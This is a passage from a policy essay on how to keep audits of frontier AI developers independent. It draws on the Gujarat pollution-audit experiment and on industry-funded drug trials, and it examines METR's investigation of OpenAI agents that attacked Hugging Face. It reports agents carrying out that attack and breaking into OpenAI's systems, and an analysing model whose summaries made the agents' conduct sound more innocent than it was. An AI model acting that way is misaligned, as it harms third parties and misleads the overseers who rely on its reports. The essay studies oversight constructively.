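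Duflo and colleagues argue that it probably wouldn't have. If the factory could still choose the auditor, it would look for a lenient one, whoever paid. An auditor could also take a higher fee without doing more work if nobody repeated the measurements. Random assignment without a fixed price might leave the auditor with too little money to do the job, and a factory could still offer a bribe.

There is some weaker evidence about two of the parts. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began. Audit firms also became more accurate at factories under the old system after a client's readings had been checked, perhaps because they realised that the engineers might check those factories too. Neither comparison was randomised, but both suggest that checking an auditor's work matters, as well as who pays the fee.

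Credit ratings provide a more direct hint about the effect of who pays. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

Gujarat extended the reform to the whole state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors at random and the factories pay a fixed fee. A factory therefore can't choose its auditor or bargain over the fee, much as American brokers can't withhold their fees from FINRA. This seems a sensible compromise, because it saves public money without giving the factory much influence. But the experiment lasted only two years, and the economists warned that the engineers who checked the auditors might eventually start colluding with them.

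### Company-funded drug trials

Medicine has much more data on how funding affects results, though none of it comes from an experiment like Gujarat's. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, covered 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. In the table, a risk ratio above 1 means company-funded studies more often had results favouring the product.

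| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95 percent interval | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 | Very low |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 | Low |

If 50 out of 100 independent trials found that a drug worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 out of 100 company-funded trials did. There is too little evidence on harms to show a difference in either direction.

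The review concludes that company funding "leads to" more favourable results, which is a stronger claim than its evidence supports, because nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random. A company may mostly fund trials of drugs it already expects to work, which would raise its success rate without any bias. It may also compare its product with a weak alternative or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. The journal version, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2018), concludes only that company-funded studies have more favourable results.

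The finding about methods is more worrying for AI audits. By the usual checklists, the company-funded studies were about as sound as the others, and they did better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment). An outsider who checked only the methods would therefore have missed whatever caused the gap. An AI evaluator could likewise carefully test an easy question that the developer had chosen.

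The results and conclusions of company-funded studies also agreed less often, at 0.83 times the rate for other studies. Readers of an AI audit would be wise to look at its results before its summary.

### Three researchers and six days at OpenAI

METR and Apollo Research are two of the best-known private organisations that study dangerous behaviour in frontier models. They generally need the developer's permission to see more than an ordinary customer can. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that developers usually grant such access through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public. The developer can strongly influence the scope and timing of the work and what the evaluator publishes.

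One recent job is an exception because the evaluators described its terms in detail. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out what they could see and publish.

The researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. The company had planned one two-day visit but invited them back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. They received more internal data than developers usually show outsiders: about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

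OpenAI set the period in scope, 26 June to 13 July, and the researchers answered seven agreed questions. Greenblatt (2026), in a post also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, lists subjects that the agreement excluded, such as how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how good its own investigation was. Earlier incidents during training and a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July were also out of scope. The evaluators could therefore describe what the agents did to Hugging Face but could not judge how well OpenAI had managed the danger.

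METR took no fee, which is its standard policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the records. It estimates that this was worth about $400,000, which would pay for more than 400 pollution audits at the Gujarat rate. An evaluator that had to pay full price for this access might not be able to investigate.

The contract let the evaluators describe the scope and terms of their work in general language. OpenAI could remove any other information that was not public. OpenAI limited the public version of the report to 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had over 100. It also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the evaluators made some changes in response.

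Two safeguards partly made up for this. When OpenAI removed something, it and the evaluators tried to agree on wording that told readers so. The evaluators could also state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an explanation, and they said it had not. Any audit contract could easily include the right to make such a statement, but it protects readers only if the evaluator is willing to embarrass the developer by using it.

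METR's work depends on good relationships with developers, and its researchers worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They acknowledged that these concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. Unlike an auditor in Gujarat, who had to worry about losing a fee, METR had to worry about losing access, and refusing payment does not remove that pressure.

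### Whether the investigation was independent

OpenAI published its own account on the same day, 26 August. It was 37 pages long, compared with 91 for the outside report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had read and commented on the evaluators' report and used their work in its own. The evaluators did not see OpenAI's account before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

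OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls the evaluators' work a "third-party assessment" and says the company also engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. OpenAI therefore chose both the evaluators and the advisers who checked its work.

In comments on the LessWrong forum about *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader praised the evaluators' work but said the report could not be called independent, because OpenAI could edit it and could refuse access next time. The reader suggested a law requiring outside investigations of serious incidents. Another reader thought the report was limited but much better than having only the company's version.

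The second reader seems right about this report, and the first seems right about what should come next. The evaluators published many details that reflect poorly on OpenAI, so the company evidently didn't use its powers to make the report flattering. But the next developer might, and readers would have trouble noticing. Even if they see that a report leaves out a subject, they can't tell what an investigator would have found.

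The evaluators' tools were also a weakness. They had too little time to read more than a thousand very long records themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they called "often-unreliable". One reader noted that most of this analysis used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself played a small part in the attack, roughly 5 percent of the activity by Greenblatt's estimate. The evaluators saw no sign that the model had intentionally misled them, but according to a footnote quoted in the same discussion, some of its summaries made the agents' conduct sound more innocent than it was. In future investigations, evaluators should be free to use a rival company's model, or at least to check a sample of the AI's answers against their own reading of the records.

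In July, before its investigation at OpenAI began, METR had called for a more thorough approach. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that it wanted companies to log such incidents and have the worst ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. Investigators would ask what motives drove the agents and how training had produced those motives. METR's investigation at OpenAI met only part of this standard, because it covered the agents' stated reasons for joining the attack but not how training had shaped them.

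### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes a more permanent arrangement. Auditors would check whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and whether its practices meet the relevant standards. They would look at the whole company, including models it uses only internally. The Hugging Face attack supports that choice, since an unreleased research model was mainly responsible and an audit of only OpenAI's products would have missed that model.

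Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers can tell how much to trust each result. At AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly examine a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential material, take less on trust and examine risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

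The two highest levels are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. To do that, they would need ways to verify what the company shows them, for example that the model they are testing is the one the company uses.

Anyone writing an international standard could use the scale to require a certain level for a certain danger. The investigation at OpenAI would be hard to place on the scale, because the researchers saw far more confidential material than most outsiders do but did not assess the company as a whole. A single number could hide that difference between access and scope, so an audit report should state its scope next to its level.

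Each audit finding would also list the conditions under which it remains valid and would lapse when they no longer held, because a developer can change a model within days. New releases and serious incidents would trigger new reviews.

### Independence rules and an auditor of auditors

To protect independence, Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor. Staff would have to wait before moving between a developer and an auditor. Developers could correct factual mistakes in a report but not influence its conclusions. The public might get a redacted version, while the developer's board and sometimes a regulator would read the full text.

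The plan is less definite about how to pay auditors. It recommends exploring arrangements that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit, but doesn't choose one. It also recommends that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund independent studies of audit quality. These would help readers tell good auditors from bad ones, but developers could still choose the bad ones.

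The most ambitious proposal is an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would have the final say over its standards, a power it would not have under SAFA's plan to set auditors' qualifications. The proposed body is modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after several accounting scandals. The PCAOB decides who may audit listed American companies, investigates auditors and can fine them.

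However, American companies still choose and pay their financial auditors. Three former SEC chairmen supported compulsory rotation when Congress was considering the 2002 law, but Duflo and colleagues note that Congress did not adopt it. A PCAOB for AI would therefore add something like Gujarat's repeat checks without changing who selects the auditor. This would clearly improve on unsupervised audits, but the new body would have to catch bad work that the market still rewarded.

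Insurers could change the incentives more directly. Brundage and colleagues want governments to clarify which AI risks insurance covers and to require audits when they buy AI for sensitive uses. An insurer that must pay for an accident has good reason to want an accurate audit, and it could choose the auditor itself, as investors do when they pay for a credit rating. This would work best for ordinary losses, because an insurer can't pay out more than it has and so has less reason to worry about the largest disasters.

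*Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 authors, including employees of METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions, all of which could gain from more demand for audits. Other authors include Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the UN panel, and Robert Trager, whose proposal for certifying countries also needs trustworthy assessments. Not all the authors endorsed every claim. But the overlap shows how few people work on these questions, so an accreditation body would have trouble finding experts with no connection to the auditors it judged.

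### Embedded evaluators and audit laws

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised to match the pledge. An evaluator who worked inside a company every day could notice problems that METR's researchers had no chance to see in six days, and might spot a danger while a model was still in training.

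A promise to admit evaluators does not settle who selects them, who pays them or whether they may publish without permission. If the developer decides all three, an embedded evaluator is not much more independent than a member of the developer's own safety team. Long contact is also a problem. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Fixed terms would help if the developer could not end one early or choose the successor.

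State lawmakers have also taken an interest in audits, with SB 315 in Illinois and AB 1405 in California, which would create a register of auditors. Gujarat's old system had compulsory audits and certified auditors, and it still failed. A register can keep out unqualified auditors, but it cannot stop a developer from choosing the most lenient one listed. A law that requires an audit should therefore also specify who chooses the auditor and who sets the fee.

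### How much of the Gujarat remedy would transfer to AI

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, and more of them wanted to take part than the researchers needed. Only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model in depth. Random assignment could still work with three evaluators, because a strict report would not affect an evaluator's chance of getting the next job. But one of the three might lack the skills to assess a particular danger, and another might have a conflict of interest.

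The threat of losing a licence would also be weaker, because striking off one of three evaluators would remove a third of the available capacity, while striking off one of 34 firms would remove very little. Evaluators would know this, so the regulator would need smaller penalties it was willing to use, such as a fine or a public correction.

An AI evaluator also needs time to learn how a developer works. For complex audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year. A public body could appoint an evaluator for three years and then replace it. The body wouldn't have to choose by lottery, as long as the developer had no say in the choice.

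One advantage of having few evaluators is that each has a reputation to lose. Even in Gujarat, there was some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. METR would be of little use if people stopped believing it. But the economists note that the few large auditors and rating agencies in American financial markets have not been reliably honest without supervision, so reputation is a poor substitute for it.

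A central fund would be easy to copy, but it would change little for an evaluator that already refuses fees. The fund could pay for the computing that METR now gets free, which would remove one favour from developers. Evaluators would also need access to the models. The AI Office can demand it in the EU, but elsewhere a developer could still turn away an evaluator that a public body had assigned.

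Even compulsory access for audits might not remove all the pressure. METR also does research that depends on developers' cooperation, and a company could punish a strict audit by ending that cooperation. The Gujarat firms that worked under both systems give some reason for optimism, because they were honest at the factories the researchers assigned while still relying on ordinary clients elsewhere. But those clients were mostly different factories, whereas an AI evaluator would often audit the same company whose help it wanted for its research.

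Repeat checks would be more valuable. In Gujarat, the engineers could measure the same chimney ten days later. A second evaluator could similarly rerun a sample of the tests on an AI model if the developer kept that version available. OpenAI shut down and encrypted the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, and METR's team could not run it. There may have been good security reasons for that, but a standard could require developers to keep such a model secure but available to investigators until they had finished.

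Written records are easier to check again than a model's behaviour. A second team could have read a random fifth of the records from OpenAI, about 260, without seeing the first team's conclusions. That team would have needed the same access to commercial secrets, doubling the number of outsiders who know them. Developers already manage a similar risk with security testers and financial auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of an audit team read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. Cleared staff from a government institute could do the same.

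Paying for accuracy would be the hardest part to copy. The economists could measure an auditor's error by comparing the auditor's dust reading with an engineer's, but nobody can measure the true chance that a model will help to cause a disaster. If a fund paid evaluators for agreeing with a second team, it might reward them for guessing that team's answer or for using the same flawed software. A bonus would make more sense for narrow facts, such as how often a model completed a given attack, than for a judgement about whether it was safe to release.

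Finally, Gujarat's regulator could close a factory, and the dirtiest factories cut their pollution when honest reports made closure more likely. Even so, roughly 30 percent of the factories in the experiment filed no audit each year, and there were signs that these included the worst polluters under the old system. A voluntary scheme for AI would probably attract the developers with the least to hide. Those that took part could still ignore an honest report if no regulator, insurer or customer acted on it.
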